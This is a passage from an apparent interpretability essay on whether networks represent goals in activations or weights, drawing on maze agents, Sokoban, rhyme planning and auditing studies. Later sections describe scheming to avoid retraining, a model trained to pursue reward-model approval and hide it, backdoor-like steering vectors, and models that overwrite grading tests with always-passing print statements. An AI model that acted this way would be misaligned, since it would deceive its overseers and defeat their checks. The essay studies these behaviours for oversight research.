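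Attributing only smaller goals to the bacterium, such as reaching sugar, would still leave the problem of predicting what the whole organism tends to bring about. Dennett wrote in 1986 that flexible behaviour in nature arises from a great deal of "locally uninterpretable" activity, which has no purpose at first and later comes to play modest roles in some larger process. If networks work like this, a researcher could correctly describe each part and still miss the objective.

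Crickets show that even a situational target may not need an internal representation. Spitzer discusses Barbara Webb's research on how a female cricket finds a male by his song. A tube in the female's body transmits sound at the frequency of her own species' song, and each burst triggers a short episode of turning and walking. The male keeps singing, so each new burst corrects her course. She doesn't need a map or a stored location for the male, although the task seems to involve recognizing the song, working out where it comes from and planning a route.

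The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots on a similar principle. Earlier robots had built a model of their surroundings, and a central processor used that model and explicit goals to decide what to do. Brooks gave his robots several layers of control, each linking sensing to action on its own. These robots coped better than earlier ones with ordinary, changing surroundings. Brooks concluded that a robot could behave intelligently without explicitly representing the world or its own intentions.

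### A controller without its cost function

A small example from control theory shows how an objective can shape a system completely and still be absent from its signals. Let x be how far some quantity is from where it should be, and let u be the correction that a controller applies at each step. The next error is

x′ = x + u.

Large errors are bad, but so are large corrections, which use energy. The designer therefore wants to minimize the total, over all future steps, of

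qx² + ru²,

where q is the penalty on error and r is the penalty on effort.

To find the best correction, suppose that the lowest possible total cost starting from error x is Px², for some number P. The controller pays qx² + ru² now and P(x + u)² for everything afterwards. Minimizing this sum over u gives

u = −Kx, where K = P/(r + P).

Putting this u back into the sum must give Px² again, which requires P² = q(r + P). Solving for P then gives K.

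| Penalty on error (q) | Penalty on effort (r) | P | K | Next error, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 3.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.236 | 0.618 | 3.82 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.828 | 0.828 | 1.72 |

A designer who cares more about error relative to effort gets a larger K and a more forceful controller. But the finished controller only multiplies x by −K. Its signals are the error and the correction, and neither of them carries q, r or P. Doubling both penalties leaves K unchanged, so the controller can't contain the penalties themselves in any form. At most, K determines their ratio:

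q/r = K²/(1 − K).

For K = 0.618 this gives 1, and for K = 0.828 it gives 4.

Recovering even the ratio requires knowing about the world outside the controller. If corrections were half as strong, so that x′ = x + 0.5u, then K = 0.618 would be the best choice for a ratio of about 0.55 instead of 1. An inspector who looked only at the controller could not tell these objectives apart. Cummins's directions likewise lead to a house only when combined with the streets.

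The formula also fits too easily, because every K between 0 and 1 is optimal for some ratio of q to r. If someone had picked 0.618 at random, the controller would still behave exactly as if it were minimizing a cost function. The claim that it has this objective therefore rests on how it got its K, or on whether describing it that way is useful.

### Planning now or acting on past planning

Another controller could store q, r and a model of how corrections affect the error, and compute K from them at every step. It would behave just like the first one as long as x′ = x + u. Dennett would attribute the same desires to both. He imagined a robot whose internal processes copy those of a person called Mary, and another whose program gives the same outputs through different computations. In his view, both robots share Mary's beliefs and desires. But a researcher looking inside the two controllers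 would find the penalties only in the second.

The two controllers behave differently when conditions change. If corrections become half as strong and the planning controller has an accurate model of the change, it raises K from 0.618 to 0.781 (with q and r both equal to 1). The fixed controller stays at 0.618, but its total cost is only about 3% higher, so this test would barely distinguish them. If corrections instead start to work in reverse, so that x′ = x − u, the planning controller changes the sign of K and brings the error to zero as before. The fixed controller makes the error 1.618 times as large at every step.

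People can also act on the results of earlier planning. Cummins contrasts a novice and an expert at appliance repair. The novice wants to get the appliance started, remembers that an unplugged appliance won't start, and works out that checking the plug is a good idea. The expert has a rule to check the plug whenever an appliance won't start. The expert is faster and makes different mistakes, because the rule doesn't include the reasoning that would justify it. A system could store this rule and consult it, or its program could simply carry it out. Cummins argues that in the second case the system no longer knows the rule at all.

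Training can replace planning with a learned policy in the same way. A network trained to imitate the novice's choices in thousands of repairs may learn to check the plug without representing the goal of a working appliance. The goal shaped the examples, but the network needs only whatever helps it reproduce them. A tool that searched its activations for the goal might then find only representations of the fault's symptoms and the next action.

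### Do brains compute values?

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about whether brains represent value. In economics, an option's value is a number on a common scale, which lets an agent compare very different things, such as an apple and an hour's rest. The activity of many neurons rises and falls with how much an animal appears to value an option, which suggests that these neurons represent value and that the animal chooses by comparing their signals. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021), in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*, proposed that brains do not ordinarily choose this way and that animals can instead learn directly which actions to take.

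The correlation is consistent with this view, because a neuron that tracked how strongly an animal was inclined to take an action would usually track the value of that action too. Similarly, a probe that predicts reward from a network's activations may instead be detecting the network's readiness to act.

*Habits Without Values* (2019), by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, presents a model of this kind for habits. Its habit system stores only how consistently the animal has taken each action in a given situation, whereas many researchers had modelled a habit as a stored estimate of how rewarding an action has been. Taking an action moves its strength part of the way toward 1 and moves the strengths of the alternatives toward 0, whatever the outcome. If each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, an action that starts at 0 reaches about 0.65 after ten repetitions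 and more than 0.99 after fifty.

This helps to explain a well-known result with rats. A rat with moderate practice at pressing a lever for food will press less once it no longer wants the food, but a rat with extensive practice often keeps pressing. In the model, the well-practised rat presses because it has pressed so often before, and its habit system contains no estimate of the food's value that could fall when the rat stops wanting the food.

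The model also has a goal-directed system, though, which chooses actions for their expected outcomes and so determines which ones are repeated enough to become habits. The model is therefore evidence that a system can contain both kinds of control, and that their relative influence can change with practice. A trained network might likewise represent its goals in unfamiliar situations and rely on fixed responses in common ones.

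### How much flexibility proves

The arguments for tacit objectives show that a system can pursue an objective without representing it, and that some of what guides any system has to be tacit. But a particular network could still have an explicit objective, because the regress could end with a tacit process that acts on an activation representing the goal.

Supporters of explicit objectives can also object that the examples are too easy. The controller's situation is described by a single number, and the cricket follows a single kind of song. A maze on a 10-by-10 grid has 180 possible wall positions, which gives 2¹⁸⁰ arrangements, or more than 10⁵⁴. A network that finds the cheese in new mazes can't have a stored response to each one. It is hard to see how fixed dispositions could do so well unless the network computed where the cheese was and how to get there.

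A fixed disposition can work in a wide range of situations. Someone who enters a maze and keeps one hand on the wall will eventually get out, provided that all the walls connect to the outer boundary and the exit is in that boundary. The person never has to represent where the exit is. So success in new situations isn't enough to show that a system represents its goal.

The wall-follower ignores shortcuts through open space and will never reach cheese in the middle of a large room. If a mouse took short routes to cheese anywhere in a new maze, and changed its route sensibly when someone blocked a passage, its behavior would be much harder to explain by such a rule. The best explanation of its behavior would probably include a representation of the cheese's location and some way of predicting where each route leads.

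That is an argument for an explicit situational target. Even if the mouse chooses its route flexibly, its standing objective could still be in the weights, like the star-seeking planner's.

A system would need to represent a standing objective explicitly if it had to reason about it. Cummins notes that a system can't use a rule as a premise, or assess it against evidence, if it merely executes the rule. A network would need some representation of its own objective to compare it with another one or work out whether it was good to have.

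*Scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training to protect its goals from being changed, does not require the system to represent its objective. A planner would have to predict that disobedience leads to retraining, and that retraining changes what it does later. If its evaluation function gave those later outcomes a low score, it would choose to behave well for now. The predictions and the score would be activations, but the objective could remain in the weights. If the planner also had an explicit description of its objective, that description could be wrong, because the planner's choices would depend on the evaluation function, not the description.

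## Whether targets that change with the situation are represented

A network that steers a mouse to cheese has to turn it left in some mazes and right in others, depending on where the cheese is. The goal of reaching cheese is the same in every maze, so the network doesn't have to compute it from the input. Anything that changes from input to input and affects behaviour has to make some difference to the activations, but something that never changes can stay in the weights. Much of the disagreement about explicit and implicit objectives depends on this difference.

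*Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* argues that an agent can't tell which actions lead to its target unless its internals use some information about the target, so in principle an overseer could find that information and learn the target before the agent reaches it. This seems right, but the information could be just a constant, as in the essay's example of a thermostat with a fixed target.

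### Why a varying target must affect the activations

Suppose a network controls a mouse in a maze and receives the maze's layout, x, and the square the mouse should go to, g. If two inputs with different values of g lead to different moves, they must also produce different activations in any layer that no connections bypass, because the rest of the network computes the move from those activations alone.

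This argument is sound, but it shows only that the activations must differ when the behaviour does. Identifying one of 256 squares takes eight bits, but choosing one of four moves takes only two, so a layer near the output could discard most of the information about the target. Two targets that both require a left turn could produce identical activations there. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the difference is a direction in activation space, or that it is all in one place. Many networks have connections that bypass a layer or part of one, so the information can take several routes at once.

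Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network keeps the target itself, in a form that its other parts use, or only what it needs for the next move.

### How a constant goal can disappear into a bias

A layer that receives both x and g computes, before any ReLU,

W_x x + W_g g + b,

where W_x and W_g are the weights on the two inputs and b is the bias. *Feature-wise transformations*, an article about ways to feed extra information into a network, calls the middle term a "conditional bias", because it shifts the layer's numbers by an amount that depends only on g. If g is the same on every input, so is the shift, and the layer can compute

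W_x x + b′, where b′ = b + W_g g.

For example, let g be 1 when the goal is cheese and 0 when it is a gem, and suppose that one unit has a weight of 4 on g and a bias of −1. A network that sometimes seeks gems needs g as an input, but in a network that only seeks cheese, g is always 1, so it can be dropped and the bias changed to 3. The unit's output stays the same on every input, and so does everything computed later in the network.

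A goal that scales activations can disappear in the same way. If the goal always multiplies some activation by 5, and the next layer multiplies the result by 2, a single weight of 10 has the same effect.

The shift is still present in the activations after folding, since the unit receives an extra 3 on every input. But an observer can't tell that this 3 is the sum of 4 for the goal and −1 for something else.

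*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* describes an imaginary maze agent that pursues either cheese or a gem, depending on a variable outside its evaluation function. That variable would itself be information about the agent's objective. The argument about situational targets also applies to an objective that can change while the network runs.

A target is constant in this sense only if it stays the same across everything the network can handle. Even if a company gives a language model the same written instructions in every conversation, the model can also follow many other instructions, so the company's instructions must affect its behaviour through its activations.

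Training also doesn't have to fold a constant goal into a bias. A network could have a hidden unit that outputs the same number for every input, which later layers use as if it were g. This network's input-output behavior would be indistinguishable from that of a network with the goal in its biases.

Some training methods could even favour the constant unit. Many penalize the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty includes biases, producing a constant shift of 4 with a plain bias adds 16 to it, while a unit with a bias of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 produces the same shift and adds 4 + 4, or 8. For a shift of 1, the plain bias adds less, 1 compared with at least 2 for the unit. Training methods often exempt biases from the penalty, and then the plain bias adds nothing.

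If training first teaches a network to pursue many goals and then rewards only one, the old pathway for g may survive because training puts no pressure on the network to remove it.

Some evidence from language models suggests that training can add a tendency in the form of a constant. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that generalize surprisingly far after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of data. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which adds a small correction to the weights. In many cases, the correction essentially added the same vector to the activations on every input, pushing the model toward some general concept. Training such a vector from scratch also produced the surprising generalization. This worked even for backdoors, where a model is supposed to behave differently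 only when a trigger appears.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports similar results for mathematics. Constant vectors improved nearly all the models tested about as much as training all their weights by reinforcement learning did, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. So a constant vector can produce much of the improvement that training does, but sometimes a model needs changes that depend on the input. These experiments involved concepts and mathematical skill, so they don't directly show that objectives work the same way.

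### Why probes need a contrast

A probe is trained by comparing activations that have different labels. Researchers can train one to find the cheese by running the network on mazes with cheese in different places and labeling each set of activations with the right square. To train one to detect cheese-seeking, they would need some activations labeled "seeks cheese" and others labeled "seeks something else". A network with a single fixed objective supplies only the first kind, so a probe that always output "seeks cheese" would be right every time without having learned anything.

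Researchers could get the missing examples from a second network that seeks gems. But networks from separate training runs differ in many ways unrelated to their objectives, including which units perform which functions. A probe could therefore learn to tell the two networks apart without detecting what either one seeks.

*High-level interpretability* reports that probes could find the location of the top right corner in all the networks studied, whatever they pursued. Finding it therefore didn't help identify the network that was trying to get there. The paper also notes that its method can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", since both require knowing where the cheese is.

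### Does the maze network represent a goal or a location?

Mini and colleagues' eleven cheese-tracking channels are an early example of a situational target that researchers could read and edit. As described earlier, writing a false location into them often drew the mouse there. One could describe the edit as changing where the mouse was trying to go or as misinforming it about where the cheese was.

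Another experiment by Mini and colleagues favours the second description. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and often the mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. Adding the vector didn't draw the mouse more strongly to the cheese, as it might have if the vector represented how much the mouse wanted it. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. These results suggest that the vector mostly represents cheese at a particular place.

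However, the channels don't represent everything in the maze equally. *High-level interpretability* describes a second probing experiment, which tested a cheese-seeking network in mazes containing both cheese and a red gem. The network's middle and later layers tracked the cheese and the mouse, but they contained about as much information about the gem as a random network's did. The gem was harder to detect than the cheese even in the input image, which might explain part of the difference. But the mouse was harder still to detect in the image, and the later layers tracked it easily. The network seems to keep information about the locations it needs for choosing a route and gradually lose information about the others.

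So the channels carry a target that changes with the situation, in the sense that they give the location of what the mouse is pursuing. As with the thermostat's dial, this location is a target because of how the rest of the network responds to it.

The mouse in Mini and colleagues' network also pursues more than one target, since it sometimes heads for the top right corner instead of the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the mouse had to choose between the two, the researchers used three distances to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been 71.4% accurate. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was near the corner or the junction. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the junction helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, though only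 walking distance should matter to a mouse that takes the best route.

Since the winning objective changes from maze to maze, something in the activations must change with it. That could be the balance between two pulls, without any activation that represents which objective is winning. Mini and colleagues made another vector by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led further into the top right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse toward the corner. When they also subtracted the cheese vector, both effects occurred with little sign of interference. That fits two separate pulls better than a single switch, although subtracting the corner vector unexpectedly did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

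### One set of channels for several targets

A network with several targets might plausibly have a separate set of channels for each. A researcher later tested this by training a smaller network on a game in which the player collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The target changes several times during each game, so the network has to keep track of which one comes next.

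The researcher put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor. As the player approached, the same channels responded to every object, and their activity rose and fell in almost the same way (the correlations averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next). The overall level of activity differed between objects. A probe reading a whole layer could identify the object with up to 99.3% accuracy, but no single channel was dedicated to one object, such as the blue key.

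In a maze without locks, the player could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. Subtracting 5.8 instead made it go to the red key 52% of the time.

The network probably uses negative activations to mark places the player still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end, as the player collected things. Raising all the activations would then resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next. If so, the edit moves the player further along its usual sequence without changing that sequence. This explanation doesn't account for why lowering the activations leads to the red key.

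Setting the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze sent the player into the remaining arm every time, whichever object was there. The signal therefore seems to mark places rather than kinds of object. The evidence comes from one small network and one game, but it shows that a network can represent its current target in a way that researchers can read and edit without having a separate feature for each target.

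### Plans in activations, planning in weights

The clearest example of activations and weights having separate roles comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its memory consists of 96 channels laid out like the board, whose activations carry over from one step to the next.

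They inspected the channels one at a time and found 59 that hold the network's plan. Most of the simpler ones correspond to a direction. For example, a high activation at some square in a "down" channel for boxes means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it down. Separate channels represent moves far in the future. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the second box's move in one of these until the first box has passed.

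Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen plan channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels for box and player movements to make the network choose a different move, and succeeded 88.1% of the time.

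The method for making plans is in the weights. The network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square on the board. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by starting a path next to them. Others extend a path by one square, forward from a box or backward from a target. Kernels that turn a corner have smaller weights than those that go straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can grow.

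Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to make the network plan further ahead. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the weights of its path-extending kernels by 1.4. The larger weights helped the network maintain a long plan but didn't change the plan's goal.

Eight of the channels mark the locations of objects, mostly targets, so the situational targets are represented in the activations. The tendency to connect boxes with targets seems to come from the kernels that start paths at both and make them grow toward each other. None of the channels that the researchers could label represents the objective of getting boxes onto targets, but they couldn't label 21 of the 96, so they may have missed one that does.

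The researchers erased only the memory stored in the other 37 channels, and the network's input includes the targets again at every step. The small effect of this erasure therefore doesn't show that target locations are unimportant.

### Reading a map in a language model

In the experiments above, the network learned a single game. Arghal and colleagues instead used a prompt to give the language model GPT-OSS-20B its task, which was to navigate a grid. The prompt contained a text map with the goal marked by the letter G and an instruction to reach it in as few steps as possible.

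Arghal and colleagues gave their probes activations from the end of the prompt, along with the coordinates of a square, and had them predict what was on that square. A small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 maps. A linear probe got 39.1%. The neural probe correctly labeled the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the map, but it also tended to label nearby squares as the goal. Its best single guess of the goal's location was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest maps. The researchers take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, which would make the map harder to find as a set of directions.

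The design of the linear probe may explain much of that gap. A linear probe adds a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates, so the activations can only change how likely "goal" is relative to "open floor" by the same factor on every square. That leaves the probe almost no way to put the goal in different places on different maps, even if two directions in the activations gave its coordinates exactly. When Arghal and colleagues had probes predict the distance to the goal, which doesn't require asking about particular squares, the linear probe did about as well as the neural one. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the linear probe explained 42% of the variation and the neural probe explained 40%.

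The researchers had less success changing the model's behaviour. They took activations from a run in which the goal or the player was somewhere else, and copied them into the original run at a single layer. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's move. Replacing the activations at every layer did change it, either at the words of the map or just before the answer.

This doesn't contradict the argument that a varying target must affect the activations. Each single-layer edit covered only some of the words in the prompt, and a language model can pass information between words at every layer. The model could have passed the goal's location to words after the map in a layer before the edit, or retrieved it again in a later layer. The edits at every layer are also hard to interpret, because replacing everything just before the answer may only replace the answer itself.

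The model's representations also change as it works. After it had reasoned in writing about its move, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The map is less useful once the model has selected a move, so a researcher who looks for the target after that point may find mainly the selected move.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

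GPT-OSS-20B was given the goal's location in its prompt and only had to retain it, whereas a model writing a rhyming poem has to choose its own target. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

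The model writes one word at a time, so it could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. To test this, the researchers used a *transcoder*, a dictionary trained to imitate the computation in the model's layers. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and that features for the sound of "it" had activated them.

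When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to write a line that ended in "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it. With "rabbit" active, the model wrote "like", which set up a comparison, but with "rabbit" suppressed, it used wording that suited "habit". The edits worked only at the line break, where the features were active. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers set the planned word to either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

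This passes all three tests set out earlier, since the researchers could read the target, change it, and get a sensible line that led to the new one. The model may not always work this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, perhaps because the dictionary lacked the right features or because the model sometimes writes without planning ahead.

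The planted words also indicate that the target doesn't include the requirement to rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the original second line ended in "night". With "green" planted, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line leads smoothly to "green", even though the poem was supposed to rhyme. The part of the model that writes toward the planned word evidently does so whether or not the word rhymes. An earlier step, which the edit bypassed, must select for rhyme.

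### Changing the target but not the pursuit

In each of these experiments, researchers could change the target by changing the input, whether by moving the cheese, loading another level, or supplying a different first line. This gave them the contrast they needed to find the target in the activations. The results are good evidence that networks often represent situational targets, sometimes in a form researchers can edit. But the networks' tendency to pursue targets of that kind stayed the same throughout.

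Suppose two networks both seek cheese. One has a constant activation that stands for "cheese", which its later layers use to select which object's location to follow. In the other, the later layers connect directly to the channels for cheese. Moving the cheese would affect both networks in the same way, and so would editing the cheese channels. The networks would differ if researchers replaced the constant activation with one that stood for "gem", but a network that has only ever pursued cheese may never produce such an activation for them to copy.

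Arghal and colleagues found a tendency that might be a small example of the missing case. Some of their maps had a key but no door, so the key was useless, but GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The prompt asked only for a short route to the goal, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe could presumably find the key's location, just as it can find the goal's. To find the tendency to collect keys, researchers would need a comparison, such as a version of the model without it.

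## Whether objectives fixed by training are represented

Researchers can get the missing comparison by training a standing objective into a model and then searching for it in the model's activations. They then know what they are looking for and have versions of the model that lack the objective.

### A model that tries to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from *reward models*. Developers train reward models to imitate human judgements, then use them to score a language model's answers during training. This version of Haiku behaves in whatever ways it has learned that reward models score highly, even if users would not want it to.

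The researchers invented 52 errors, or biases, in how reward models score answers. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and penalise answers that advise people to see a doctor. The researchers first trained the model on many made-up documents, including news stories, company memos and paper abstracts, that presented these biases as real. Afterwards it could describe the biases, but it exploited them about as rarely as the original Haiku did. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the 52, leaving the other five out of this stage.

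The model also began to exploit the five held-out biases, and it acted on biases it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of them about reward models' bias toward code blocks, and a question about a different article. The model sometimes put its answer in an unnecessary code block. It acted on the reported biases of reward models more often than on those of other groups, such as mathematicians.

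A model that had learned only 47 habits would not do this, so Marks and colleagues say their model has a general objective. Under their behavioural definition, a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including new ones. This leaves open whether the model represents the objective.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, then challenged four teams to find out. Three teams had access to the training data and succeeded. On the fastest team, one researcher did it in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The 90-minute result is weaker evidence about the model's internals than it seems, because Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's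 prompt would also have turned up the documents the researcher had found.

### The biases as a concept the model uses

Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model with a transcoder trained on ordinary text and the made-up documents, but not on conversations. Within the documents, one of the transcoder's features was active almost only in passages about the biases or the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them.

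The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. When they formatted these as messages to the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays, the feature was active in all 100. Without the formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were each active in 19% to 100% of the formatted texts, but in no more than 3% of the unformatted ones.

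Within conversations, then, the main feature is nearly constant. A network that only conversed could fold such a constant into its bias terms, the constants added at each layer. But this model can also continue stories, articles and computer code, and the habits that reward models score highly appear mainly when it plays the Assistant. Something in its activations has to differ between the two situations. The model activates a concept of the reward models' biases, which is more informative than the difference alone, because a signal for "this is a conversation", with weights leading from it to each separate habit, could also have produced that difference.

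The concept also affects what the model writes. One held-out bias favours poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such an ending from about 48% to about 12%. Another favours telling users to call 911 when a question involves the law. After a list of top law schools, 42% of the model's continuations mentioned calling 911, and 56% urged the user to vote, which is one of the trained biases. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so these cases may be clearer than most.

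The features carry information about the biases and influence behaviour, but it's less certain that they represent a goal. After training on the documents alone, the model already had the information but made little use of it, so the later training must have changed either when the concept becomes active or how the rest of the network responds to it.

Examining the model as it was between the two training stages could help separate these possibilities. If the concept was already active in every conversation, the later training must have changed its effects, and the pursuit of reward models' approval is in the weights. If the later training made the concept active, the activations would show part of what that training did. A better test would be to replace the bias features with a representation of another group's preferences, such as those of mathematicians. If the model then pleased mathematicians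 as skilfully as it had pleased reward models, the features would be working as a replaceable goal.

### A habit that mostly bypasses the concept

The chocolate bias works differently. When a user asked the model to name the best soup ingredient in one word, it answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other ingredients, which are active in recipes without chocolate, contributed more. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had "hardwired" chocolate into the model's response to recipes in general.

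Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak influence can still determine the answer when another is nearly as likely. The model therefore has a concept of the biases that it applies to poems it was never trained to make worse, and a direct association between recipes and chocolate that mostly doesn't depend on that concept.

Directly trained behaviours could plausibly become hardwired, since the model practised them and could produce them without working out why, while held-out behaviours could come only from the general concept. But the law school example counts against a simple rule, because training had also rewarded the advice to vote, and that advice disappeared completely when the researchers suppressed the bias features. It is not clear why training hardwired the chocolate behaviour more than the voting advice.

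### The same objective in an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents, then trained the model to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This model also learned to exploit held-out biases. Versions that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised worse, so knowing about the biases and practising some of them is not always enough to produce the general objective.

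Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model's activations with a standard sparse autoencoder that was available before the experiment and had not been trained on the made-up documents. They ranked its latents by their activity at the marker that opens the Assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One was active where the model exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same latent was active on the documents about the biases. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a common mechanism for these behaviours and connected it with the content of the documents.

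In the original Llama, however, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, along with some material on machine learning. Several of the biases involve adding technical-looking details, so a latent for technical writing might be active on them anyway. That would not explain its activity on the biases about films and voting. To test whether the latent causes the model to exploit the biases, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model stops.

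Someone who didn't already know the objective would probably have labelled this latent "technical text" and not investigated it further. The researchers say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team uncover the objective.

### What the documents had already supplied

Both models had learned about the objective from documents before training rewarded them for pursuing it. A goal of pleasing reward models could refer to the concept those documents had taught, so these experiments may make explicit objectives look more common than they are.

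Marks and colleagues also trained models without the documents, keeping the rest of the training. These models showed much less of the reward-pleasing behaviour, including on the held-out biases, so much of the generalisation came from knowledge of the biases. This supports the idea that the model uses a concept to pursue its objective, but it also means that the experiment can't show what training on reward would produce without such a concept.

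The arrangement is less artificial for language models than it may sound, because they train on text before anyone rewards them, and some of that text describes reward models and ways of cheating on tests. A language model therefore usually has some concepts related to the objective developers train it on. The problem is more serious for networks that learn from reward without this background, and for objectives that no text describes.

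### A game-playing agent trained only by reward

The small agent that researchers redirected by copying weights into it is a network of about five million parameters, according to *Searching for Goals*. It plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It trained for a billion steps of play, receiving rewards for a list of achievements, and had no documents to learn from.

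Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals and subgoals no better than probes on its observations, because what the agent can see and is carrying usually makes the best next step clear. Editing the activations with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals either.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals internally, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in another format, and the researchers could probe only for goals they had thought of. Still, their failure to steer the agent counts against the simplest version of the explicit view, in which each goal has a direction in the activations that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

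The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to get as much reward as the retrained copy. Copying other sets of weights made it craft torches or build bridges across water.

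These weights might evaluate how well each action serves a goal. *Searching for Goals* leans towards the more modest explanation that they strengthen reflexes the agent already had, so that it attacks more readily when it sees a cow. The agent also seemed to have separate weights for particular goals, rather than one common set that could direct it towards any goal. Because the extra training created the changes, the transplants show where a new preference can be stored, which may not be where the agent's original objective was.

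### Language models that learn to cheat without instructions

Language models can also acquire new tendencies from reward alone, but they start with far more concepts than the Craftax agent. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models programming problems and the ability to overwrite the tests that graded their solutions. No prompt suggested overwriting the tests. At first the models often rewrote the tests but failed them anyway, because the new tests still checked the solutions. They went back to solving the problems honestly, with little success, and then returned to cheating by replacing the tests with print statements that always passed.

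To find out which concepts were active as this happened, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences unrelated to programming that differed only in whether they involved an illegitimate shortcut. They took the average difference in activations as a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction rose as cheating became more common. A cheating attempt scored higher than an honest one about 97% of the time. For directions representing wordiness, formality and coding style, the figure was 51% to 57%, little better than chance.

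Repeating the procedure after training gave almost exactly the same direction. Reward had evidently made the models use an existing concept more, without changing it much. That fits the idea that training reuses existing concepts when they are available. But Wu and Tang compared only concepts they had chosen in advance, so they might have missed a new one produced by training. The direction may also indicate only that the model is taking a shortcut, without representing a goal of taking one.

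*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how success is measured. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found directions for it in coding tasks and used them to edit a model's activations as it worked. The edits also reduced reward hacking in other domains. A coding habit such as overwriting tests could hardly explain that, so something more general seems to underlie reward hacking across these domains. This could be a goal of getting reward or a broad tendency to cut corners.

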